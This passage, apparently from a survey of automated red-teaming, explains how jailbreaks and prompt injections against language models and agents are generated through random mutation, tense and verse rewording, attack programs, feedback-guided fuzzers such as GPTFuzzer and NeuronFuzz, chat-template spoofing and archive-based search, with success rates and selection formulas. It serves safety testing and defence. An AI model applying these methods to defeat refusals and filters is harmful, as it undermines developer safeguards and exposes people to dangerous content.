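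Combining changes often fails too. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested all 132 ordered pairs of 12 changes on 520 harmful requests, using three older models. They counted a pair as useful only if both changes were still present in the final text and the pair succeeded more often than either change alone. Most pairs failed this test, some because one change cancelled the other. For example, a paraphraser may remove odd formatting that an earlier change added.

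### Random changes without feedback

The simplest way to use mutation is to make random changes until one works. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) tested this on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. A program scrambled letters, switched capitals at random and altered individual characters, then sent the result to the target. It repeated this, without using the target's earlier answers to choose the next change, until the target gave a harmful answer or it had made *N* attempts.

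Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, unchanged. With random changes to the requests, it gave harmful answers to 41% of them within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. A run of 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost $9 and produced harmful answers to half the requests.

Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) within *N* attempts roughly followed a power law:

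−log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*)

The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are enough to estimate *a* and *b*. Using natural logarithms, −log(0.41) is about 0.89 and −log(0.78) is about 0.25. A hundredfold increase in *N* therefore divided −log(ASR) by about 3.6, so 100^*b* ≈ 3.6, which gives *b* ≈ 0.28 and *a* ≈ 0.89 × 3.6 ≈ 3.2. With these values, the law gives a success rate of about 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000. When the success rate is high, −log(ASR) is close to the share of requests that are still unbroken, so ten times as many attempts roughly halves that share.

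Some requests are much harder to break than others, as with the tasks in CAISI's repeated attacks, so after breaking the easy ones, the attacker spends most further attempts on the hard ones. If all requests were equally easy to break, a 41% success rate within 100 attempts would imply a rate of over 99% within 1,000.

When Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts on text models, it predicted the result at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models that ended up with the highest success rates. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the exponent isn't fixed. In his experiments on small open-weight models, the exponent kept rising with *N*, and a power law fitted to 100 attempts was very inaccurate at 10,000. Most of these experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of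 the text, but a check with character changes gave the same pattern. The 62% above is fairly reliable because it lies between two measurements, but the 88% extrapolates beyond them and is probably too low if Biroli is right.

A judge's mistakes also matter more when there are many attempts, because a single false alarm in 10,000 attempts counts as a success. In Biroli's experiments, two automated judges scored the same answers. One flagged 4.4% of them as unsafe and the other flagged 0.3%. Human reviewers agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. To catch false alarms, Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged answer by hand.

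Across 500 attempts on three models, the random changes produced between 3.5 and 22 times as many successes as resending the unchanged request. But when Hughes and colleagues sent the successful prompts again, they got harmful answers only about 30% of the time, and they found no pattern that separated successful changes from unsuccessful ones. For a regression suite, it is therefore better to save the original request, the program that makes the changes and the number of attempts than to save a single successful variant.

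Repeated attempts also need to differ. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their early runs had sent the same prompt a hundred times to a target with its randomness switched off, so the attempts amounted to one. They now recommend counting the distinct responses. In their later tests, random character changes succeeded on between 62 and 92 of 100 requests against three undefended open-weight models, but on at most 3 with the SAGE defence in place.

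### Changing only the tense

Random noise reveals little about why a model fails. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) isolated a single change, rewording harmful requests as questions about how people did these things in the past. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 20 versions of each of 100 requests and counted an attack as successful if at least one version drew a harmful answer.

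| Target | Direct request | Past tense, within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% |

Part of the increase comes from having 20 attempts, but a single past-tense attempt succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o. The figures also depend on the judge. The table uses GPT-4's judgments, but with Llama-3 70B as the judge, the success rate on GPT-4o was 65%. Future-tense requests worked less well, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This suggests that the past tense itself mattered, and that the models treated questions about history as less harmful.

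The weakness was easy to fix once someone had found it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 requests and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, but the model also refused 22% of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%. At 2%, the attack still worked 24% of the time, but the model refused only 6% of the borderline requests.

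Other changes of style have since exposed similar gaps in newer models. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) compares harmful requests written in prose with matching requests in verse. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) reports that verse succeeded up to 18 times as often as the equivalent prose, and that folktales succeeded slightly more often than verse. The researchers then removed poetic devices from the verse to see which ones mattered. No single device was necessary or sufficient, and harmful answers became more likely as stylistic irregularities and word substitutions accumulated. Training a model against rhyme alone would therefore probably not solve the problem.

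### Attacks as small programs

*h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a small programming language in which each change to a text, such as putting it in the past tense or in cipher, is a function that takes in text and returns text. A program can chain these functions to translate a request, split it into fragments and put the fragments in a role-play prompt. The library includes ready-made functions, such as Base64 encoding and persuasive rewriting. Of its two general functions, one adds any chosen text before or after the request, and the other runs any Python function on it.

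The search starts from a pool of 22 known attacks written as programs in this language. In each round, the system gives a language model 15 programs from the pool, and the model writes 20 new ones. The system runs each valid new program on five harmful requests, and a judge model scores the answers. Programs that score above the pool's average join the pool for later rounds.

The examples have to include both programs that already work and ones that might lead to new kinds of attack. The best of the three selection methods tested gives each program a random priority, drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters *λts* and *λt*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the program's success rate, *t* is the round and *λ* is a constant. The distribution has mean *s* and variance *s*(1 − *s*)/(*λt* + 1). Because the variance shrinks as *t* grows, priorities are largely random in early rounds and follow the success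 rates closely in later ones. GPTFuzzer, an earlier tool, also feeds its results back into the search, but it mutates whole templates.

The 20 best programs averaged over 80% success against GPT-4o by the tenth round. These scores are rough because a test on five requests can only give a multiple of 20%. On a separate set of 50 requests, the best program reached 94% on GPT-4o, 50 points above the best of the known attacks, and 90% on Llama-3 70B. The best result on Claude 3 Sonnet was 44%, after Anthropic had noticed the experiments and added filters to the researchers' account. Programs tuned to one model often did poorly on another.

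Longer h4rm3l programs tended to succeed more often. Bugnot and colleagues found that most pairs of changes fail, but they tried every pair, whereas h4rm3l's search kept building on combinations that had already worked.

Ready-made changes of this kind now rarely work on leading models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, applied six of h4rm3l's changes, including Base64, ciphers and role-play, to 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of five judge models confirmed 80 successes in 46,956 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Claude Fable 5 (0.04%). Rewriting each request once with a persuasion strategy succeeded 3.0% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.4% on Fable 5. Persuasion succeeded 7.6% of the time on the newer Fable 5.1, which Franco did not test with h4rm3l's changes. Franco used the six changes as fixed transformations, without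 h4rm3l's search, so their low success rates are weak evidence of how well a search aimed at these models would do.

### Expanding one attack to train a filter

Defenders can use variants too. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied what a developer can do after seeing one successful example of an attack. Their method, which they call proliferation, keeps the technique and changes the goal, the reverse of mutation as defined here. A language model summarises the strategy behind the observed attack, then writes new attacks in the same style for other harmful requests. They generated up to 1,000 variants for each of six attack strategies, trained a small classifier on the variants and harmless user messages, and placed it in front of three target models.

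The classifier cut the average success rate by 99.6% for new attacks using the same strategies and by 93.6% for unseen variants. It barely increased refusals of harmless requests. When the researchers trained the classifier on copies of the single observed example, 12% of attacks across both test sets succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they trained it on 1,000 variants per strategy. A filter made of text-matching rules also did well on the same-strategy attacks, but its effectiveness dropped much more than the classifier's on the unseen variants.

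These unseen variants were fairly similar to the training attacks. For the cipher strategy, the classifier was trained on a letter-shifting code and numerical character codes, then tested on Morse code. For the strategy of filling the context with examples of compliance, the test used more examples. The 93.6% therefore shows that the filter copes with mutated versions of known attacks, but not how it would handle a new technique. The attackers also didn't adapt to the filter, and Peng and colleagues warn that someone who knew how it worked might design an attack to get around it.

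A set of variants also needs harmless prompts, or a defence can pass by refusing everything that resembles the attack. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairs to a model's internal activity, expands each jailbreak into 29 related prompts. Nineteen are harmful, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings. The other ten are harmless, and either keep the structure of the original request or reuse its alarming words in an innocent question.

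### Keeping the goal intact

A variant tests the original goal only if it still contains the same request. Hughes and colleagues limited their random changes so that the request stayed intelligible. Attacks on agents leave less room for error. In the Slack example, scrambling the text on Bob's page could also scramble the phishing link. The program that checks for that link would then record the attack as failed even if the agent had obeyed.

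Rewording can shift the goal more subtly. A question about how people once did something can prompt a historical account, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that many of the answers from OpenAI's o1 models were too general to help an attacker much. *PAST2HARM* (2026), which extends the past-tense attack to models that also handle images, instructs the rewriting model to preserve the full intent of the original request.

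*The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) proposes an automatic check that converts the original request and the rewrite into vectors representing their meaning and measures how close the vectors are, with a penalty for near-verbatim copies. Similarity is an imperfect guide, because a request in a cipher can have the same goal as the original and look nothing like it, while a small change of wording can turn an order into a question about history.

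It is safer to judge the target's answer against the original goal, and doing so can change the result considerably. Of the 67 requests on which the code version beat SAGE, only 24 produced an answer with operationally useful details. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) notes that ciphers and rare languages often get past refusals but probably damage the quality of the answer, and that this damage may lessen as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), by Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, has since measured such a trend by running 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks. Jailbreaking reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's performance by an average of 33.1%, but Claude Opus 4.6's by only 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Testers can therefore no longer assume that a heavily disguised request will get a useless answer.

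### More cases than ideas

Mutation can produce many cases quickly. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that an automated agent ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. The agent built them from 68 goals, three attack types and five transformations. The article warns that people can easily mistake a dashboard full of critical findings for security. Another hundred goals would have produced hundreds more cases without adding a new way of attacking.

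Variants that share a technique also tend to succeed or fail together. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) describes a test of a defence that paraphrases each incoming prompt seven times and takes a vote on the results. The paraphrasing was meant to disrupt attacks, but it preserved the meaning that some attacks rely on. Those attacks succeeded 16% of the time on average with the defence, and about 13% without it. For any one prompt, the seven paraphrases usually either all succeeded or all failed. A tester therefore learns little more from seven such variants than from one, and counting them separately makes the success rate look more precise than it is.

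A mutation produces a new technique when it changes how the attack works. Putting a plain request into a cipher or a story does this, but rewording the story does not. An automated search can make such a change if its operations allow it. h4rm3l's search produced attacks using Morse code and Pig Latin, neither of which was in its starting examples. Doumbouya and colleagues think the encodings that were in those examples, such as Base64, probably led to them.

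The search still relied heavily on human ideas. When Doumbouya and colleagues allowed only the two general operations, which can in principle express any change to a text, the 20 best programs averaged below 70% even after 80 rounds. WildTeaming recombines tactics that people had already used. AutoPI can move from its seed's technique to others because it works through a list of them.

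## Fuzzing: repeated mutation guided by feedback

A fuzzer uses the results of earlier attacks to decide which one to change next, whereas Best-of-N jailbreaking makes each random change without using earlier results. Fuzzing comes from software testing. In 1990, Barton Miller and colleagues fed random characters to standard Unix programs and crashed many of them. But random input rarely gets far into a program, because most of it fails the first check for a valid format. Later fuzzers therefore started from valid inputs and made small changes to them.

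American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), one of the best known of these, also records which branches of the program each input reaches. If a mutated input reaches a branch that no earlier input reached, AFL saves it and mutates it further, even if the program didn't crash. For example, a program might crash only on a file that has a valid header, is marked as an old version and contains an oversized field. Random changes would almost never produce all three at once, but AFL can find them one at a time because each one reaches a new branch.

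A language model provides neither of these signals. When an attack succeeds, the model returns text instead of crashing, and a person or a judge model has to decide whether the text is harmful. The model also runs essentially the same calculations on every input, so an unsuccessful attack can't show progress by reaching new branches. Most fuzzers for language models use a judge to detect success but have no real substitute for branch coverage.

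### GPTFuzzer's loop

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, adapted AFL's method to jailbreaks. Their pool began with 77 templates that people had posted online. A template is a text, such as a role-play scenario, with a gap into which any harmful question fits. Each round has five steps:

1. Select a template from the pool.
2. Have a language model mutate it.
3. Put the test questions into the new template and send them to the target.
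4. Have a judge score the answers.
5. Add the new template to the pool if at least one answer counts as harmful, and otherwise discard it.

The rounds continue until the query budget runs out.

Selection matters because some templates are much better starting points than others, and the fuzzer can only find out which by spending queries on them. GPTFuzzer gives each template a score:

score = *r̄* + *c*√(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1))

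Here *r̄* is the template's average reward so far, *n* is the number of times the fuzzer has selected the template, *N* is the total number of selections and *c* is a constant. When the fuzzer tests many questions at once, the reward is the share of them on which the new template succeeded. The first term favours templates that have worked (exploitation), and the second favours templates the fuzzer has seldom tried (exploration).

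The following example uses invented counts for three templates after 30 selections, with *c* set to 0.5.

| Template | Times selected | Average reward | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| B | 8 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The fuzzer selects C, the worst performer so far, because two tries are weak evidence that it is bad. If the new mutant of C breaks nothing, C's average falls to 0.07 and its score to 0.72, and the fuzzer goes back to A. If the mutant breaks 40% of the questions, C's average rises to 0.20 and its score stays at about 0.85, so the fuzzer continues with C. The constant *c* controls how readily the fuzzer retries poor performers that have had few tries. With *c* at 0.2, A would have scored 0.61 and C 0.40 in the first comparison, so the fuzzer would have chosen A and given C its third try much later.

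Yu and colleagues found that when the fuzzer selected templates by this score alone, it tended to keep choosing one successful template and its descendants. They therefore arranged the pool as a tree, in which each mutant is a child of the template it came from, and used a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs. The fuzzer starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest score, with *N* now counting visits to the parent, until it reaches a template without children.

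Two changes to the standard method keep the search broad. At each step, the fuzzer has a fixed chance of stopping and using the template it has reached. Without this, it could never again select a template that already had children. The reward for a success also shrinks with depth, down to a set minimum, so a success far down a long line of descendants adds less than one on a new branch near the root.

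ChatGPT carried out each mutation using one of five instructions, none of which changes the harmful question. *Generate* produces a template in the same style with different content, *Crossover* merges two templates, *Expand* adds sentences at the start, *Shorten* condenses the template, and *Rephrase* rewords it.

To build the judge, Yu and colleagues labelled 7,700 ChatGPT answers by hand and trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on most of them. They counted an answer as a success if it gave forbidden content with a warning attached, but not if it played the requested role and withheld the content. On 1,540 answers to questions outside its training set, the judge wrongly flagged 2.7% of the harmless answers and missed 5.9% of the harmful ones. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.2% of the harmless answers and took nearly an hour and a half, compared with 37 seconds for the judge. OpenAI's moderation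 filter caught only 13% of the harmful answers, possibly because instructions for a crime need not contain alarming words.

Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from 2023, was the hardest of the three main targets. Between them, the 77 original templates worked on 54 of 100 questions, and the best single template worked on 20. GPTFuzzer could then make up to 50,000 queries, enough to try 500 new templates on every question. Its best template worked on 60% of the questions, and its five best together worked on 87%.

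With random selection in place of the tree search, the best template broke 37% of the questions. Selecting by score without the tree reached 55%, close enough to the tree search's 60% that the difference could be chance. The variety of mutations mattered about as much as selection. When Yu and colleagues allowed only one of the five operators, the best template broke between 23% (Shorten) and 47% (Crossover) of the questions.

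In a separate run, the fuzzer kept only templates that worked on three models at once. The five best got Claude 2 to answer about 90% of a new set of questions and GPT-4 to answer over 60%, though the fuzzer had queried neither model during the search. These models are long outdated, but later fuzzers use much the same loop.

### Wasting fewer queries

*TURBOFUZZLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025), from Amazon Web Services, reports two practical problems with GPTFuzzer. Its templates often succeeded on the same easy questions and failed on the hard ones. It also tried every template on every question, even plainly useless templates, so with 200 questions, a limit of 4,000 queries allows only 20 templates.

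TurboFuzzLLM goes through the questions in random order and abandons a template if the first 10% produce no success, so a useless template uses 20 queries instead of 200. It also has five more mutations, and it learns from earlier rounds which mutation works best on the descendants of each original template.

With 4,000 queries each against GPT-4o, TurboFuzzLLM succeeded on 98% of the questions and GPTFuzzer on 28%. TurboFuzzLLM averaged 20 queries per success, compared with 73 for GPTFuzzer. Goel and colleagues then removed the upgrades in turn. The success rate was 76% without the new selection rules and 54% without the new mutations. Without the early exit, which stops the fuzzer from wasting queries, it was 31%, barely better than GPTFuzzer, so the other upgrades achieved little on their own.

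The early exit can discard useful templates, though. If a template would break only 2 of the 200 questions, perhaps the two hardest, there is an 81% chance that neither is among the first 20 tried. Goel and colleagues added an option to rerun a template unchanged, so that it can later be tried on the questions it skipped, but a template stays in the pool only if it has already broken at least one question.

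### Mutating the chat template

Both of these tools mutate the user's message. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead mutates the chat template, the fixed formatting that software wraps around a conversation before the model reads it. Chat templates are unrelated to the jailbreak templates above. They contain a system message, speaker labels, markers between messages, and a cue for the model to reply. A developer trains the model on conversations in one such format, and the model's refusals can depend on that format.

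TemplateFuzz has one mutation rule for each part of the chat template, including one that inserts invented earlier turns of the conversation, and it can apply several rules to the same template. A template also scores higher if the model answers general-knowledge questions correctly, because a model with damaged formatting may stop refusing and produce nonsense. TemplateFuzz's best templates reduced accuracy by 1.1% on average, while an earlier attack that deleted the chat template cut the accuracy of Llama-3-8B by 30%.

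Across twelve open-weight models, TemplateFuzz's five best templates succeeded on an average of 98.2% of 520 harmful questions. GPTFuzzer averaged about 89% in the same test and TurboFuzzLLM about 84%, which reverses the order that Goel and colleagues had found. The reversal is probably due to the budget. Shen and colleagues gave each tool 100 templates but did not limit the queries spent on each, so TurboFuzzLLM's early stopping gave it no advantage. When they attacked 50 questions one at a time on Llama-2-7B, with 100 queries for each, TemplateFuzz succeeded on 47, TurboFuzzLLM on 33 and GPTFuzzer on 15. A comparison between fuzzers therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the budget limited templates or queries.

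The 98.2% also depends on an unusual attacker, one who can edit the chat template. Someone with that access is generally running the model on their own hardware and could retrain it to stop refusing. The result is more relevant to a developer who wants to know how much a model's refusals depend on formatting. For commercial models, whose chat templates users cannot change, Shen and colleagues imitated the mutated formatting inside an ordinary message. The five best versions succeeded on 80% of 100 questions with GPT-4, 89% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 100% with DeepSeek-Reasoner. These models are at least one generation old, but the attack is the same structural spoofing that human contestants use against agents.

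### Fuzzing injections against agents

A fuzzer gets even less feedback when it attacks an agent, because each trial requires running a whole task and often shows only whether the attack succeeded. *PROMPTFUZZ* (2024) describes a tree search like GPTFuzzer's for prompt injections. *AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents that use tools.

AgentVigil uses the same five mutations as GPTFuzzer. Its main addition is to the score, which combines the share of tasks an injection hijacks with a bonus for hijacking tasks that no earlier injection had. An injection that hijacks one hard task can therefore outrank one that hijacks several easy tasks. To save money, Wang and colleagues tried each new injection on a random sample of the tasks.

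On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the agent's model, the benchmark's handwritten attacks succeeded on 38% of tasks. The injections AgentVigil started with, which Wang and colleagues had gathered from published research and other sources, succeeded on 63% before any fuzzing. Ten rounds of fuzzing, with 30 new injections, raised this to 71%. Better seeds therefore accounted for 25 points of the 33-point improvement, and the search for 8. On a second benchmark, of agents that shop and browse, the search could try 100 new injections and contributed more. The handwritten attacks succeeded on 36% of tasks, the starting injections on 54% and the fuzzed injections on 70%.

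The injections that AgentVigil found were closely fitted to their target. They still worked 65% of the time against o3-mini on AgentDojo tasks that the fuzzer had not used. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they succeeded on only 3% of the original tasks, compared with 12% for handwritten attacks. Wang and colleagues suspect that Claude was more vulnerable to simple attacks than to elaborate ones. The fuzzed injections also became less successful than the handwritten ones under a defence that repeats the user's instructions after every tool call. Their success rate fell from 71% to 12%, while the handwritten attacks fell from 38% to 21%. A tester who fuzzed the undefended agent and then used the same injections to test the defence would have overrated it. Fuzzing the defended agent might have produced better attacks.

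### False successes

Software fuzzers look for crashes, which are hard to mistake for anything else, but a fuzzer for language models relies on a judge that can be wrong. GPTFuzzer is especially sensitive to the judge's errors because a single flagged response is enough to put a new template in the pool. Suppose a template is useless and the target refuses all 100 questions. If the judge has an independent 2.7% chance of wrongly flagging each refusal, the probability of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.973^100, or about 94%. With GPT-4's error rate of 8.2%, almost every useless template would enter the pool.

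The real figure is probably much lower, because blunt refusals are easy to classify and most errors occur on ambiguous answers. Yu and colleagues note that the answers their judge got wrong were often also hard for people to classify. Still, a false success does more damage in a fuzzer than in an ordinary test. The new template enters the pool with no prior selections, so the exploration term soon leads the fuzzer to select it. Repeated selection also favours whatever the judge accepts, so if the judge tends to mistake a certain kind of answer for a success, templates that produce such answers will multiply.

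TemplateFuzz partly protects against this by adding a template to its tree only when the template's success rate is above average. But its judge is a list of phrases typical of refusal or compliance, which Shen and colleagues refined until it agreed with a judge model more than 90% of the time. This judge is fast, but a search could satisfy it with answers that open agreeably and then say nothing useful. A tester can limit the problem by having a slower, better judge recheck each template before it is added, which adds little time because most templates never get that far.

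### Narrow pools

GPTFuzzer keeps templates that work, rather than ones that do something new as AFL does, so its pool can fill with minor variants of one successful idea. Yu and colleagues drew the search trees and found that without their changes to the score, most of the search went into a few lineages. Their tree search spread the effort across more branches, but two branches can contain the same technique. They acknowledge that the new templates often share expressions and structures, and that finding a truly new pattern of attack remains difficult.

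TurboFuzzLLM may make this worse, because its most valuable new mutation copies what has already succeeded. The mutation shows a language model how one of the ten best templates found so far differs from its original, and has the model make the same changes to another template. Removing this mutation cut success on GPT-4o from 98% to 61%, more than removing any other. Goel and colleagues count 38 successful templates, compared with GPTFuzzer's 8, but the count does not show how many techniques the templates contain. AgentVigil's bonus rewards success on new tasks, which is closer to what AFL does, although an attacker can also break a new task with an old technique. None of these tools scores technique coverage directly.

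### Dependence on the starting seeds

The starting templates affect how quickly a fuzzer succeeds. Yu and colleagues took the 46 questions for which no original template had jailbroken Llama-2-7B and fuzzed each with up to 500 queries, starting from different subsets of their templates.

| Starting templates | Questions broken, of 46 | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| The five most successful | 46 | 22 |
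| All that had broken any question | 45 | 106 |
| All 77 | 43 | 178 |
| Only those that had broken none | 21 | 359 |

Templates that had failed on every question could still produce successful descendants. Given 50,000 queries across all 100 questions, their five best descendants succeeded on 93% of the questions, compared with 96% for the five best descendants of the five most successful templates. Enough queries could make up for poor seeds, at least on Llama-2-7B.

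AgentVigil, which had a much smaller budget, did not have the same success. When Wang and colleagues replaced its starting collection with AgentDojo's handwritten attacks, it stopped improving after about four rounds. A regular supply of new seeds from incidents and contests may help a fuzzer more than a better search rule, particularly when each trial is expensive.

### Targets that almost always refuse

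Against a strong target, nearly every mutant fails, and the fuzzer cannot distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts. *NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) tested 4,000 harmful requests in known jailbreak templates. The attacks succeeded 38.75% of the time on Gemma-3-4B, 1.2% on the newer Gemma-4-E4B and 0.35% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

At a success rate of 0.35%, 14 of the 4,000 attempts succeeded. A judge with the same error rates as GPTFuzzer's would flag about 13 of these and 108 refusals, so roughly nine in ten of the successes it reported would be false. The judge is as accurate as before, but true successes are now so rare that its false positives outnumber them. A fuzzer guided by its verdicts would mostly keep prompts that the model refused and the judge mislabeled.

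Xu and colleagues replaced the missing signal with one from inside the model. They put harmful and harmless requests into the same jailbreak templates and looked for neurons (individual units of the network) that were consistently more active for the harmful requests. Using the same template for both helped to avoid picking neurons that react to the template's style. A simple classifier combines these neurons' activity into an alarm score between 0 and 1, and the fuzzer rewards templates that lower the score.

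The score is available as soon as the model has read the prompt, so the fuzzer only has to wait for an answer and judge it at the final check. The fuzzer can also use calculus to find which words in the template affect the score most, and change only those. A small language model suggests replacements that fit the sentence.

To test whether the score tracked success, Xu and colleagues sorted the 4,000 prompts into ten bands by score. On the three models with enough successes to compare, the success rate fell almost steadily as the alarm rose, with rank correlations between −0.93 and −0.98. GPT-OSS-20B had only 14 successes, too few for this check, although the score is most needed for targets of this kind.

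The fuzzing results are better evidence on that point. On GPT-OSS-20B, NeuronFuzz found a working template for 96 of 100 harmful questions, while the unmodified seeds had worked for none. LLM-Fuzzer, which uses GPTFuzzer's tree search and judges the model's answers, found one for 48, and each success took an average of 304 answers. On Gemma-4-E4B, NeuronFuzz succeeded on 76 questions and LLM-Fuzzer on 49. Fuzzing guided only by the model's answers was therefore less effective on these models, but it still worked for about half the questions. To reduce judging errors, Xu and colleagues had two judge models score every answer and asked people to settle disagreements.

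The method requires access to the model's internals, which only the developer has for a commercial model. Outsiders can search on an open-weight model instead and hope that the results carry over. Templates that Xu and colleagues found this way succeeded 44% of the time on average against six proprietary models.

### Coverage inside the model

NeuronFuzz's score measures how close an attack is to succeeding, while AFL tracks whether an input reaches new branches in a program. Researchers have looked for an equivalent of branch coverage inside neural networks since 2017. The simplest version, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons whose activation rises above a chosen threshold on at least one input in the test set. Other versions divide each neuron's activation range into intervals and count how many the tests reach, or check whether a test pushes a neuron outside the range seen in training.

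A coverage measure is useful to a fuzzer only if it leads to failures. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Antidote or Placebo?* for seven measures on language models including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They took 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and made two altered sets, mostly by changing characters or words. The changes were similar in both sets, but only those in the first made the model answer wrongly. If coverage pointed to failures, the first set should have raised it clearly more than the second.

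The errors and the harmless noise raised coverage by almost the same amount, with an average difference of about 0.3 percentage points across all measures and model types. On models of the Llama-2 type, one measure, which counts neurons pushed outside their training range, rose by 22.1 points with the errors and 21.6 points with the harmless noise. The first figure alone would have made the measure look like an excellent detector of failures. Using coverage to guide the creation of new inputs increased the number of errors found by less than 5%.

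The coarser measures also reach their maximum quickly. With a low threshold, the 5,000 ordinary inputs already activated every neuron in BERT, leaving a fuzzer no new neurons to activate. Tracking combinations of neurons in a large model takes a great deal of computation.

Coverage did better as an indicator of variety. It tracked how widely the inputs were spread in 26 of 33 combinations of measure and model, and how evenly they covered the categories in 30. It could therefore help a tester notice that a set of attacks is repetitive, even though it poorly predicts which new inputs will fail.

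Ren and colleagues studied wrong answers rather than jailbreaks. An earlier study of jailbreaks, *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024), found that malicious and normal queries produce significantly different neuron coverage, and used the difference to detect jailbreaks and prioritize tests. Unusual coverage doesn't establish that a test has found a new failure, because the model may still refuse the malicious query that produced it.

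*RACC* (2026) argues that the older measures treat all neurons alike when only some are relevant to safety, and proposes measuring coverage of the internal representations tied to safety concepts. This would require less computation and remove much of the irrelevant variation. To be useful to a fuzzer, the new measure would still have to rise more for attacks that succeed than for similar attacks that the model refuses, a test the older measures failed.

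## Cases written by prompted language models

A prompted language model can write attacks from a description alone, so a tester can ask for a kind of attack that is missing from the collection, but the cases are only as varied as the descriptions.

### Questions from a one-line prompt

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, using questions that Gopher also wrote. They gave Gopher, which continued whatever text it received, the start of a numbered list headed "List of questions to ask someone" and let it fill in the first item. Repeating this with random sampling produced half a million different questions. A classifier flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) as offensive.

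A second method added five of these questions to the list as examples. Each question's chance of being picked was proportional to e^(10*r*), where *r* is the classifier's probability that the chatbot's reply was offensive. A question with *r* = 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one with *r* = 0.1. The new questions drew offensive replies more often than the earlier ones and were about as varied. Perez and colleagues also trained the model that wrote the questions, partly by reinforcement learning.

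Prompting made it easy to test for a different failure, because a new prompt typically took a few minutes to write. Given a heading that asked for questions about a person's phone number, Gopher wrote 100,000 new questions, and 3,206 of the chatbot's replies contained phone numbers. Some were real suicide helpline numbers given in the wrong context. The same approach found one home address, which was apparently made up, and the researchers concluded that the risk was low.

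That conclusion holds only for the kinds of question Gopher tended to write. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that a model's biases make some topics common and others rare, and they generated hundreds of thousands of questions partly to reach the rare ones. Gopher's questions also differed from people's. In an earlier dataset of human attacks on chatbots, 36% of the opening questions were offensive, compared with 2.3% of Gopher's first batch. Of the 100 phrases most closely linked to offensive replies, 37 did not appear in the human dataset.

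Most of Gopher's questions were innocent, and they worked because only a written prompt governed the chatbot's behaviour. To test a model trained to refuse, a tester has to ask the generating model for deliberate attacks and specify how they should work.

### An archive with a cell for each kind of attack

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) sets the kinds of attack in advance, using a grid of ten risk categories, such as criminal planning, and ten attack styles, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that pair. The design comes from MAP-Elites, an evolutionary search method that keeps the best solution of each kind instead of only the best overall.

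In each round, the system draws a prompt at random from the archive and picks a different cell to improve. It might draw a role-play prompt about criminal planning and pick the cell for fraud with misspellings. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, first to change the risk and then to change the style. If the result shares too much wording with the original, the system discards it. Otherwise the target answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares that answer with the target's answer to the prompt already in the cell. The new prompt replaces the existing one if the target's answer to it is less safe.

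The system works mostly on cells whose current prompts are weak. The judge compares two answers instead of scoring each one because, with scores, a prompt that had the top score could never be replaced, even by a better one. The judge votes several times with the order of the answers swapped, since judge models can favour an answer because of its position.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the archive's prompts worked on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, two small open-weight models of the time. The search did better when it borrowed prompts from other cells than when it wrote each prompt from scratch or rewrote prompts only within their own cells.

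A full grid can still contain many versions of nearly the same attack. The system files each prompt under the requested style without checking that the prompt uses it. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter for shared wording, the success rate rose to 99%, but a measure of overlap between the prompts nearly doubled because the search reused effective prompts across cells. The standard for "unsafe" was also fairly loose. When the researchers aimed the method at 100 specific harmful behaviours, it produced 41 of them according to one classifier and 7 according to another.

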